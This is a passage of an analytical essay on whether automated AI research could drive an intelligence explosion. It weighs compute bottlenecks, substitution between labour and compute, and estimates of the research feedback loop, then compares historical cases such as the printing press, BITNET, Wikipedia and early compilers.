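The missing compute matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion from software alone. Human researchers got more chips every year, but in this scenario AI researchers would have a fixed stock. If they can only test an algorithm by running an experiment that uses a lot of compute, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

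How serious this is depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and compute, $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute. (In Tadepalli's model, $\sigma$ described substitution between research tasks.) Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine compute for experiments, $K$, and labour, $L$, into a single measure of research effort:

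$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute. Suppose that the two inputs start out equal and have equal weights, and that compute then stays fixed while labour grows. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level.

| $\sigma$ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
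|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and research effort has a ceiling. Algorithms can keep improving faster and faster only if past discoveries make new ones easier to find. But in that case progress would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The ceiling may still be high. At a $\sigma$ of 0.8, unlimited labour increases research effort 16-fold, which could speed up progress a lot without causing an explosion.

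When $\sigma$ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The condition for acceleration is again that $r$ exceeds 1. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, research effort has no ceiling, but labour counts only according to its weight, $1-\gamma$, so acceleration requires $(1-\gamma)r$ to exceed 1.

This weighting alone makes a large difference. Cunningham and colleagues show that, while progress is steady, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with each input weighted by its share of research spending. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Language models became roughly three times as efficient to train each year. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, then

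$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3.7 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2.3} \approx 0.96.$$

That estimate applies to a company whose labour and compute both grow. If compute stops growing, only labour contributes, with a weight of one third, and the effective $r$ falls to about 0.3. The same adjustment reduces the estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.5, and even the top of its range from 2.4 to 0.8. Davidson and Houlden's reduction was smaller because they gave labour a weight of one half in their simulation.

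### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this shift indicates how easily compute replaces labour. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

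They then allowed for the growing size of AI models. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best current one, the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments that compute allows, rather than the amount of compute. Compute became cheaper, but models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they could not do without the experiments. This version gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

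The data are weak for both estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio was constant, but any change over time would distort them. It could distort the second estimate especially badly, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this. The ratio is also doubtful for 2024, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

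The first estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of compute. One alternative method gave 0.89, which would make the inputs complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in these checks.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first uses better data, but taking the size of training runs into account changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. The study therefore leaves $\sigma$ almost as uncertain as before, though it shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether researchers need experiments near full size.

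### Getting more from the same chips

Better algorithms are one way AI researchers might work around a shortage of compute, because they also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought points out that if someone finds a way to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size. But this helps less if the experiments have to keep up with the frontier. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, an algorithm that makes training twice as efficient also makes the frontier model twice as large in effective terms, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

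AI could also choose and run its experiments better. With plenty of labour available, it could look for bugs before each run, study earlier results more closely and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear. How much this would help depends on how much compute researchers now waste. If half of it goes to experiments that careful planning would have avoided, avoiding them all would give a one-time doubling of the useful work done on the same chips.

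Smaller tests could ease the compute bottleneck. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A company that can rely on tests a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, this gain is fixed and does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To escape the bottleneck this way, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

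Research could also shift to methods that need little compute, such as prompting, fine-tuning and better software around the model. Forethought thinks these workarounds could sustain fast progress, though it would probably be slower than with more chips. It therefore lowers its best guess for $r$ with fixed hardware from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Small tests are useful only if their results carry over to large models, and some important results have not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, and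 a researcher who compared the two only on small models would have underestimated it. Some other improvements, such as a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training), seemed to help equally at every size.

According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of this work, the efficiency of pretraining, the main phase of training, rose about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale (doubling every 9 months) but only 1.5-fold at small scale (doubling every 21 months). Some past progress may therefore have depended on growing compute. If so, estimates of $r$ based on it are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

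Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capabilities are

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T,$$

where $A$ is the level of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, even a brilliant new algorithm adds nothing until the company has more compute.

They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at its current scale, as academic researchers with little compute already do to some extent. Past data can't show how well that search would work, because frontier companies have never had to rely on it.

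### Progress that comes from data

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most of it does. Companies have learned to filter the text used in pretraining, and they spend heavily on examples and practice tasks for the later stages of training. If better data explains much of the progress, a company with better algorithms but no new data might improve much more slowly than the estimates of $r$ suggest.

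The effect on automation depends on the kind of data. Filtering text seems to bring a one-time gain. Practice tasks are more promising, because AI could help design them and developers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier language-model research finding that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If this continues, data need not become a bottleneck.

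### The length of training runs

Even with enough chips and data, the months needed to train each new model limit how many rounds of self-improvement fit into a year, as in the growth models. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take only three months. This requires the time per round to keep falling towards zero, which is the demanding condition that Ord identified.

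The research needed for those gains also takes time. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months. At that rate, a 30-fold gain takes almost two and a half years. Training time would become the main constraint only if automated research were far faster than that.

Developers also have some choice over how long training runs last. They accept long runs because finishing sooner has drawbacks, but they would have more reason to accept those drawbacks when progress is rapid. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though it treats the question as open.

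### How strong the feedback loop is now

Instead of asking what would happen after full automation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop was in 2026. They rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $R$ is research effort, including people, AI and compute for experiments, $C$ is AI capabilities and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. The second factor is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much capabilities increase as algorithms improve.

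They set $r$ at 1 because efficiency, staff and experimental compute had each grown roughly threefold a year. They estimate the third factor from the relationship between training compute and the ECI, assuming that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute. This factor is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. For the product to equal 1, the second factor must be $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make research about 15% more productive.

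The threshold follows from the figures for a year of progress. With $r$ at 1, research effort has to triple each time efficiency triples, or the next tripling will take longer. If each point of AI capability raises research effort by about 15%, the year's 7-point gain roughly triples it. At 9% per point, the gain multiplies effort by only about 1.9, and the company needs more people or chips to make up the difference.

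Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reports are very likely too high and note that people's work is only part of what goes into research. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be 4.4%.

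However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to be rising. If the first eight points made researchers 1.5 times as productive, the last eight would have multiplied their productivity by a further 2.7, or 13% per point. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests agents had become much more useful to it.

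The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that AI software as a whole, including improvements made after pretraining, becomes ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, $r$ is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of the current figure. If agents already make research effort grow fivefold a year, while efficiency only triples, $r$ is 0.7 and the threshold is about 23%. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

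Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 post on the blog *Noahpinion*, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.7 times. If Naam's other two factors matched theirs, his estimate would mean that each ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, so 16 points would make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive instead of four times.

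The choice of evidence can easily produce a difference this large. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% relies on what engineers say about their own productivity, while Naam emphasises how little research AI completes alone. Without help, OpenAI's models had an 80% success rate only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark trends suggested about four hours for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Naam admits that the tasks are not directly comparable. A model that needs frequent help can also save a researcher a lot of time, so the 15-minute result is better evidence against full automation than against a large speed-up.

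Company budgets provide another way to estimate the second factor. If companies spend their research money efficiently, the share that goes to running AI reflects how much AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI copies, and they multiply this figure by the share. The share is not public. If it is a tenth, each point adds 1.5% to 3%, and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam estimates. The loop would reach the threshold only if running AI took at least half of all research spending. The method may be out of date because it depends on a 2023 estimate of how capability trades off against the number of copies.

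### Experiments that could narrow the range

The historical data are hard to interpret mainly because people, chips and models all grew together. An experiment could separate their effects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though varying AI labour instead of human labour would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

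The experiment would have to test a wide range of labour inputs. In the substitution table, doubling the labour raises research effort by a factor of 1.39 if $\sigma$ is 0.8 and 1.41 if it is 1. No realistic trial could detect that difference, even though research effort has a ceiling only at the lower value. With 100 times the labour, the factors are 5.3 and 10, which would be much easier to tell apart. No company can give a team 100 times as many human colleagues, but it might be able to give it 100 times as many AI agents.

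Researchers could also train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, to see whether new data or new algorithms matter more. They could test many algorithms on successively larger models, to find out how often results from small models also hold for large ones. The largest of these runs would need as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could do them. Those companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, which would make the 15% threshold much less uncertain.

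## Comparisons of places that gained printing or the internet early

Economists who study older technologies also have to separate causes that grew together. They often do this by comparing cities or universities that got a technology early with similar ones that got it late, to see whether the early ones then did better.

These comparisons include places that gained the technology late because growth can have many causes, and the late places suggest what would have happened without the technology. Book production, for example, was rising long before Gutenberg. In *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) estimated that Western Europe's output of manuscripts and printed books grew by about 1% a year on average from the sixth century to the eighteenth. Crediting the press with all the growth after 1450 would therefore include a trend that was already centuries old.

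The comparison fails if the early places would have pulled ahead anyway. Researchers can check whether those places were growing faster before the technology arrived, and can allow for known differences such as size. Ideally, they also find a cause of early adoption that was unrelated to a place's prospects.

### What the press made cheaper

A printer sets the type once for a whole print run, while a scribe has to write out the text for every copy. *New Media and Market Structure*, a preliminary draft by Dittmar and Seabold (2017), gives figures for a 1483 edition of Plato's dialogues. Setting the type cost 3 florins for every 20 pages, and the press printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe charged about 1 florin to copy 20 pages. For every 20 pages, typesetting therefore cost about 0.003 florins per copy, less than 1/300 of what the scribe charged.

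The price of books fell much less, by about two thirds in real terms between 1450 and 1500, according to estimates collected by Dittmar (2011) in *Information Technology and Economic Change*. Paper was still expensive, and someone still had to ink the type, pull the press and transport the heavy books. As in Amdahl's law, but with costs instead of time, the costs that printing didn't reduce limited how far the price could fall.

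The two-thirds fall still transformed the market. Our World in Data quotes Buringh and Van Zanden's estimate that Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the whole fourteenth century.

### European cities with and without a press

Economists had found no sign that printing affected national productivity or income per person, and one had called its economic effect "unmeasurably small". Dittmar therefore looked at cities. Of 1,811 historic cities in his data, 205 had a press by 1500. Few cities have usable income records from the time, so he measured their success by population. Deaths outnumbered births in cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, usually with better wages or opportunities.

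The table shows how much more the cities that had a press by 1500 grew than other cities, after allowing for population, universities, ports, rivers, political institutions and country. Dittmar measures growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the later population divided by the earlier one.

| Period | Extra growth (log points) | Extra growth (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.07 (not significant) | 7 |
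| 1500–1600 | 0.19 | 21 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.26 | 30 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.30 | 35 |

The first row is a check on whether these cities were already growing much faster for other reasons. The average press arrived in 1476, so any such difference should already appear in the fifteenth century. The later rows are cumulative, and almost two thirds of the 300-year advantage came in the first century, although the set of cities differs slightly from row to row. Over 100 years, 21% is about 0.2% a year.

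The growth models predict roughly this pattern, a jump followed by a return towards the old pace, for a technology that enlarges the pool of contributors once. But city population is only a weak proxy for knowledge, and it is uncertain whether the advantage faded. When Dittmar used only the 202 cities with figures for every century, the advantage was 0.34 log points in the sixteenth century, 0.13 in the seventeenth and 0.19 in the eighteenth. The last two estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are too imprecise to show that the advantage had gone.

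Most of the gain from having a press went to ports. Among other cities, those with a press grew by only 0.10 log points more in the sixteenth century, which is not statistically significant. Among ports the difference was 1.39 log points, which would make a port with a press four times as large by 1600 as it would otherwise have been. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 16 ports with a press and 29 without. Dittmar argues that printed books taught skills that paid best in long-distance trade. Ports were slightly less likely than other cities to get a press early, which supports his argument because it suggests that printers were not simply choosing the places with the best commercial prospects.

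### Distance from Mainz

But printers chose where to go. They needed a financial backer and steady customers, and they tended to settle in large cities. The 30% of cities with a press had 58% of the urban population in 1500. Adjusting for city size removes part of the resulting bias, but printers may also have noticed signs of a city's promise that don't survive in any historical record.

Dittmar's way round this relies on how printing spread from Mainz. The hard part of Gutenberg's invention was casting metal type, which needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. The method was a trade secret, known in the 1450s to only a few men in Mainz. Most printers who later set up presses across Europe had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners, or had learned from former apprentices. They spread outwards from Mainz, and a printer who had found a profitable city had little reason to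 move on. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get an early press, whatever its prospects.

Economists call a variable like distance from Mainz an *instrument*. Dittmar estimates that a city twice as far from Mainz was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500 and grew by about 0.02 log points less over the next century. If distance affected growth only through printing, the difference in the chance of having a press must explain the whole difference in growth. Having a press would then add $0.02/0.04$, or 0.5, log points to a city's growth. With unrounded figures, Dittmar gets 0.58, which means 78% more growth.

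This is almost four times the simple estimate, and there are reasons to doubt it. Its standard error is 0.29, so the 95% range runs from about 1% to over 200%. Cities near Mainz may also have already been growing faster before printing. Dittmar's check on earlier growth found no statistically significant relationship with distance from Mainz, but the estimated effect of distance was larger before printing (−0.05) than afterwards (−0.03), though less precise. However, an earlier version of the analysis, which compared cities within the same country, found an effect of the opposite sign for the fifteenth century, which was also not significant.

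Dittmar also repeated the test with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and only distance from Mainz gave a significant result. The estimates for the other cities ranged from −14 to 2.2 log points, and a test that imprecise would probably have missed a real effect. The 21% figure seems safer, and the instrument modestly supports the view that printers' choices do not fully explain it.

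### What a comparison between cities leaves out

If a merchant moved from a town without a press to a city with one, the town shrank and the city grew, but Europe had no more merchants than before. Comparing the two places would still count the whole difference in their growth as an effect of printing. Dittmar attributes 18% to 68% of sixteenth-century city growth to printing. This estimate assumes that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of others, and he offers some evidence for that.

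The comparison also has an error in the other direction, because it misses any benefit that all cities shared. Cities without presses could still buy books, and their merchants could learn from people who had read them. The comparison measures what a city gained by having its own press in a Europe that already had printing, and the effect of printing on the whole continent could be larger or smaller.

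The local advantage existed only because books were hard to transport, being heavy, fragile and easily damaged by damp. Shipping and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Printers in one city often reprinted a book published in another instead of importing it.

### Merchants' manuals and competing printers

Presses printed prayer books, pamphlets and textbooks, which presumably had different effects. Historians and economists have studied merchants' manuals in particular, which taught arithmetic, bookkeeping, currency conversion and how to calculate interest. The oldest known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was written for young people who wanted to go into trade.

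Many of the methods in these manuals were much older than printing. Merchants in northern Italy were using new accounting methods by the 1300s, but they spread slowly until printers published them. Arabic numerals reached Europe in the 1200s but were little used for centuries. Frans de Pape, an Antwerp cloth merchant, switched from Roman to Arabic numerals in his records in the 1560s, more than a hundred years after the first press.

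In their draft, Dittmar and Seabold matched a catalogue of 1,151 merchants' manuals to records of almost 300,000 editions printed before 1600. Among 239 cities that had printers, those with twice as many manuals had roughly 12% more population growth over the century. After controlling for manuals, having twice as many books of all kinds was associated with less than 1% more growth. These are correlations, and merchants in a city whose trade was about to boom might well have wanted more manuals.

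One study used the deaths of printers to separate supply from demand. About 40% of printing cities had a single firm, and where there were several, the firms often agreed not to compete. A complete set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, which also kept newcomers out. When a master printer died, his agreements with other firms usually died with him, and new printers moved in. The timing of a death presumably had little to do with the city's economic prospects.

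*New media, competition and growth*, an earlier study of over 7,000 printing firms, found that a firm's output fell when its owner died young, but the city's total output rose and stayed higher. According to the 2017 draft, deaths among printers of merchants' manuals led to more manuals and more city growth, while deaths of other printers had no effect on growth. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019), a later version of the work, again used printers' deaths to confirm the links between competition, what printers published and how cities developed.

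Competition also made books cheaper. Dittmar and Seabold report in an article for LSE that local prices fell by 25% when one more printing firm entered a city. Cities with one printer and cities with five used the same machine, so much of the effect people attribute to the technology depended on who owned it and whether they had rivals.

Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, studied city growth using data on 5.5 million books published between 1450 and 1800. He compared each city with itself at different times, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between cities. Book production predicted later population growth, and the link was strongest for books on technology and finance. Science books as a whole had no significant link to growth.

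Printing could still have helped science despite that last result, because a better astronomy book need not bring migrants to the city that printed it. Universities offer more direct evidence. Before printing, the median professor at one Italian university earned about the same as a skilled worker. After presses spread through Italy, professors' pay rose sharply, and it rose most for those who taught scientific subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. Universities also began to devote a larger share of their courses to these subjects. Dittmar finds that scientific activity and invention then started to grow across cities, especially in places that had printing, universities and political competition together.

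### Eisenstein, Johns and the reliability of print

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein gave the best-known explanation of how printing helped science in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). A scribe copies the errors of earlier scribes and adds new ones, so a table of planetary positions becomes less accurate with repeated copying. A printed edition gives readers in different countries the same table. An astronomer who finds a mistake can write to the publisher or print a correction, and the next edition can be more accurate.

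Eisenstein also stressed how many books a single reader could now own. The young Tycho Brahe could compare tables based on Ptolemy and tables based on Copernicus with the sky and see that neither was accurate. A scholar of an earlier century might have had to travel between libraries to see the same texts, and could not have been sure his copies were reliable.

Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were far less fixed than this. A seventeenth-century reader could not assume that a book contained what its author had written. Printers corrected pages partway through a run but still used the uncorrected sheets, so copies of the same edition could differ. Rivals reprinted successful books without permission and introduced mistakes. An unauthorised edition of Galileo's *Sidereus Nuncius* appeared in Frankfurt in the same year as the original, with crude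 versions of his pictures of the Moon.

Johns concluded that print became reliable because people worked to make it so. Booksellers built reputations, the London printers' guild kept a register of who had the right to publish what, and scientific societies vouched for the books they supported. On his account, another society with the same press could have had a much less trustworthy print culture.

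Eisenstein and Johns disagree partly about degree. Eisenstein knew that printed books contained errors, and their printed lists of corrections were part of her argument. An edition whose errors readers can identify is still better than a hundred manuscripts with different errors. Johns is more persuasive about timing. If readers needed institutions to tell them which books to trust, cheap copies came first and the full benefit to science came generations later. The city comparisons can't settle the question, because cities could benefit from manuals of commercial arithmetic even if the manuals had a few misprints.

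### Whether printing improved printing

Dittmar and Seabold find that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7% after allowing for differences in content and format. They compare this with modern rates of productivity growth. At 1.7% a year, prices fall by about 82% in a hundred years.

Book prices fell much more slowly after 1500. Estimates from Dutch records put the price of books in 1500 at about a third of its level before Gutenberg, and in 1800 at about a sixth. That is a decline of 2.2% a year over the first 50 years and 0.2% a year over the next 300. English prices also levelled off in the sixteenth century. If printing had steadily improved its own technology, one would expect prices to have kept falling at the early rate or faster.

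Even the early decline in book prices owed a lot to growing competition among printers and to longer print runs, not just to better machines. Longer runs spread the cost of setting the type over more copies. Type casting probably improved too. Dittmar cites an analysis of a papal document that Gutenberg printed in 1456, which found hundreds of different versions of each letter. Gutenberg may therefore have cast only a few letters at a time, and later printers may have learned to cast them in quantity.

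Those printers learned from their masters and from practice. The trade kept its methods secret, and the first known printed description of how to cast type appeared only in 1540, in Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*, about 90 years after the first press. By then, cities near Mainz no longer had an advantage in acquiring presses. Printed instructions may have helped printing spread, but that is different from making a better press.

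The printing press changed little between 1500 and 1780. Printers replaced the wooden screw with a metal one and made the moving parts run more smoothly, but a printer of 1500 could have worked a press of 1780 with little instruction. Two people at a wooden hand press printed at most about 250 sheets an hour. Around 1800, Earl Stanhope built an iron press that could print a larger area with one pull and less effort, though it was not much faster. Friedrich Koenig's steam-driven press, which *The Times* of London began using in 1814, was much faster, printing about 1,100 sheets an hour.

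The iron and the steam engine that improved the printing press came from other industries. The engineers who developed them had read books, so printing may well have contributed to its own improvement by spreading technical knowledge. If so, the effect took over three centuries, and nobody can say how much of the improvement to credit to books. In the meantime, the industry met rising demand mostly by building more presses of the same kind.

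The loop was so weak because more books did not directly supply the iron, machining and power needed to make a better press. Having more readers also did not make printers work faster by hand.

### Universities on an early network

In a column for VoxEU, Dittmar calls printing arguably the closest historical parallel to the internet. The internet is easier to study in one respect, because there are records of when each university connected and what its researchers published each year. BITNET was the first network that American academics outside computer science used widely. It began in 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale, and it carried email, files and mailing lists. A new member usually joined by paying for a line to an existing member.

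In *Restructuring Research* (2008), Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb used the gradual spread of BITNET to test whether pairs of American universities collaborated more once both were connected, compared with pairs that were not yet connected. They measured collaboration by counting the papers that engineers at both universities wrote together in seven leading journals. Following the same pairs over time removes permanent differences, such as two famous universities always working together a lot.

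Pairs of universities connected by email collaborated more. Middle-ranked universities gained most, largely because their engineers wrote more papers with colleagues at top-ranked ones. The effect was strongest for universities near each other, which would be surprising if email simply replaced travel. One explanation is that people mostly used email to keep working with colleagues they could also meet in person.

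Joint papers can increase without any increase in discoveries if engineers simply replace local co-authors with ones in other cities. *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to measuring output. It follows about 3,100 life scientists at more than 300 American institutions over 25 years. Scientists published more and worked with more new co-authors once BITNET was available on their campus. Women gained more than men, and scientists at less prestigious institutions gained more than those at elite ones.

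Ding and colleagues interpret this as an equalising effect. Scientists at elite universities already had well-informed colleagues nearby and were more likely to hear about new work early, so the network gave them less new information. The finding is plausible, but neither study has anything comparable to distance from Mainz to help separate the network's effect from other causes. Universities that joined early may also have been investing in their research in other ways, such as hiring or buying better computers, which could explain some of the gain.

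### A randomised test with Wikipedia

Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley avoided this difficulty by deciding themselves which topics Wikipedia would cover early. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), they commissioned articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, published a randomly chosen half, and held back the rest. They later compared the wording of new papers in chemistry journals with the wording of both sets.

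The papers moved closer to the articles that had appeared on Wikipedia than to those that had not. Chance alone determined which topics went online, so it is unlikely that the published topics were about to become more popular anyway. Thompson and Hanley also found that researchers with less access to traditional sources such as journals benefited disproportionately.

This design is the most convincing of the four, but its question is the narrowest. It shows that chemists read Wikipedia and that what they read affects what they write. Reading it may have led them to better results or only changed how they described the same ones, so the change in wording cannot show how many months of research Wikipedia saved.

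### The cases side by side

| | Printing press | BITNET | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | About 21% more city growth in a century (78% with the instrument, very uncertain) | More joint papers, more publications per scientist | A detectable change in the wording of papers |
| Time to appear | Within a century, often after decades | Years | A few years at most |
| Who gained most | Ports, merchants, professors of science | Middle-ranked universities, women, scientists outside elite institutions | Researchers with less access to journals |
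| Sped up its own improvement | Hardly, for about 350 years | Probably, through the people who used networks | Not tested |

The results cannot be compared by size because some are measured in population, others in papers or wording. None of these directly measures how fast knowledge grew.

The delays appear shorter in the later cases partly because of how often the data were recorded. Dittmar has population figures only once a century, so he could not have detected an effect within ten years. Other evidence does suggest that printing took effect slowly. Merchants took generations to adopt the numerals in their manuals, whereas a scientist with an email account could use it the same day because she already had training, a laboratory and colleagues to write to.

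In all three cases, the people who gained most, such as merchants in ports and scientists at lesser-known universities, could use knowledge but had found it hard to get. Easier access helped less for people who already had the knowledge, and presumably also for those who had no use for it.

The case that a technology sped up its own improvement is stronger for the internet than for printing. Network engineers have circulated technical standards and code over networks since the 1970s, and from 1991 programmers who had mostly never met used the internet to build Linux, the operating system that now runs much of it. A better network made it easier to organise work on the next one. But people still wrote the standards and the code, and the studies comparing places that gained access early and late did not measure how much faster the work went. The internet's effect on national productivity is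 harder to trace.

### What carries over to AI

When a scientist asks an AI system to explain a method from another field, the system does much the same job as a merchants' manual or a Wikipedia article. The older cases are a reasonable guide to this use. They suggest that the gains are real but add up slowly, go first to people who lacked access, and depend on price and competition as well as the technology.

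Comparisons of places that gained printing or the internet early are a poor guide to the effects of automating AI research. Printing and the internet added researchers only by helping people become researchers, which takes years of education. Dittmar's 0.2% a year is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of AI that supplies research labour itself. It also can't be used to estimate the returns parameter $r$.

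The long stagnation of the hand press doesn't show that AI will stagnate. Printed material was of little use for building presses, while much of what AI systems produce is software, and much of AI research consists of writing and testing software. But the example does count against the common inference that an important technology must have a strong feedback loop. Printing helped to split the Catholic Church and changed how Europe did business, even though the press itself barely improved.

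With printing, preparing a text became 300 times cheaper per copy, books became about three times cheaper within 50 years, and cities with presses grew about 0.2% a year faster. These figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. But the gap between the gain on the task and its wider effects resembles one in AI, between the gains that Anthropic's staff reported and the pace that METR measured.

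Johns's objection also applies to AI, since output that is easy to produce is less useful when nobody knows whether to trust it. If AI systems produce results faster than people can check them, laboratories will need some equivalent of the reputations and registers that made print reliable. Those took generations to develop, but software can test some kinds of results automatically, which no printer could do for a book.

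It will be difficult to compare early and late adopters of AI. A company can release a new model to most of the world within days, which leaves few late adopters. The groups that get models months early are mainly the companies that build them, and these also have more chips, more money and unusually skilled staff. Comparing their progress with a university's would have the same problem as the printing comparisons, where printers chose large cities.

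In a variant of the randomised experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose, a company could give its own research teams a new model in random order, a few weeks apart. This would avoid the need for an instrument. But the teams share one stock of chips, so if the early teams use their AI agents to run more experiments, the late teams may have to wait longer to run theirs. The measured gain would then include this delay. Dittmar's comparison would have the same problem if a city with a press drew its merchants from a neighbouring town without one.

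## Computing as a technology that helped design its successors

Computers helped engineers build better computers almost from the start, whereas printed books were of little use for building a better press. Engineers have used each generation of computers to write the software for the next and to design its chips. This makes computing the closest precedent for AI that does AI research. Economists also have long records of how fast computers improved and how much research that took.

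### Compilers

Programmers in the early 1950s wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a particular computer carries out, and kept track of where every value sat in its memory. John Backus, who led the development of the Fortran language at IBM, recalled that programming and debugging accounted for up to three quarters of the cost of operating a computer. Fortran, which IBM delivered in 1957, let people write formulas that resembled algebra. A program called a compiler translated these into machine code.

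In their 1957 paper on Fortran, Backus's team described a programmer who, after a one-day course, wrote a program in four hours using 47 Fortran statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. He thought that writing those instructions by hand might have taken three days, plus time for debugging. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a speed-up of about six times for this one task.

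The compiler automated translation and bookkeeping, but the programmer still had to decide what to calculate and how, and to find errors in his reasoning. The first run of that 47-statement program gave a wrong answer, and he found the faulty statement by studying the output.

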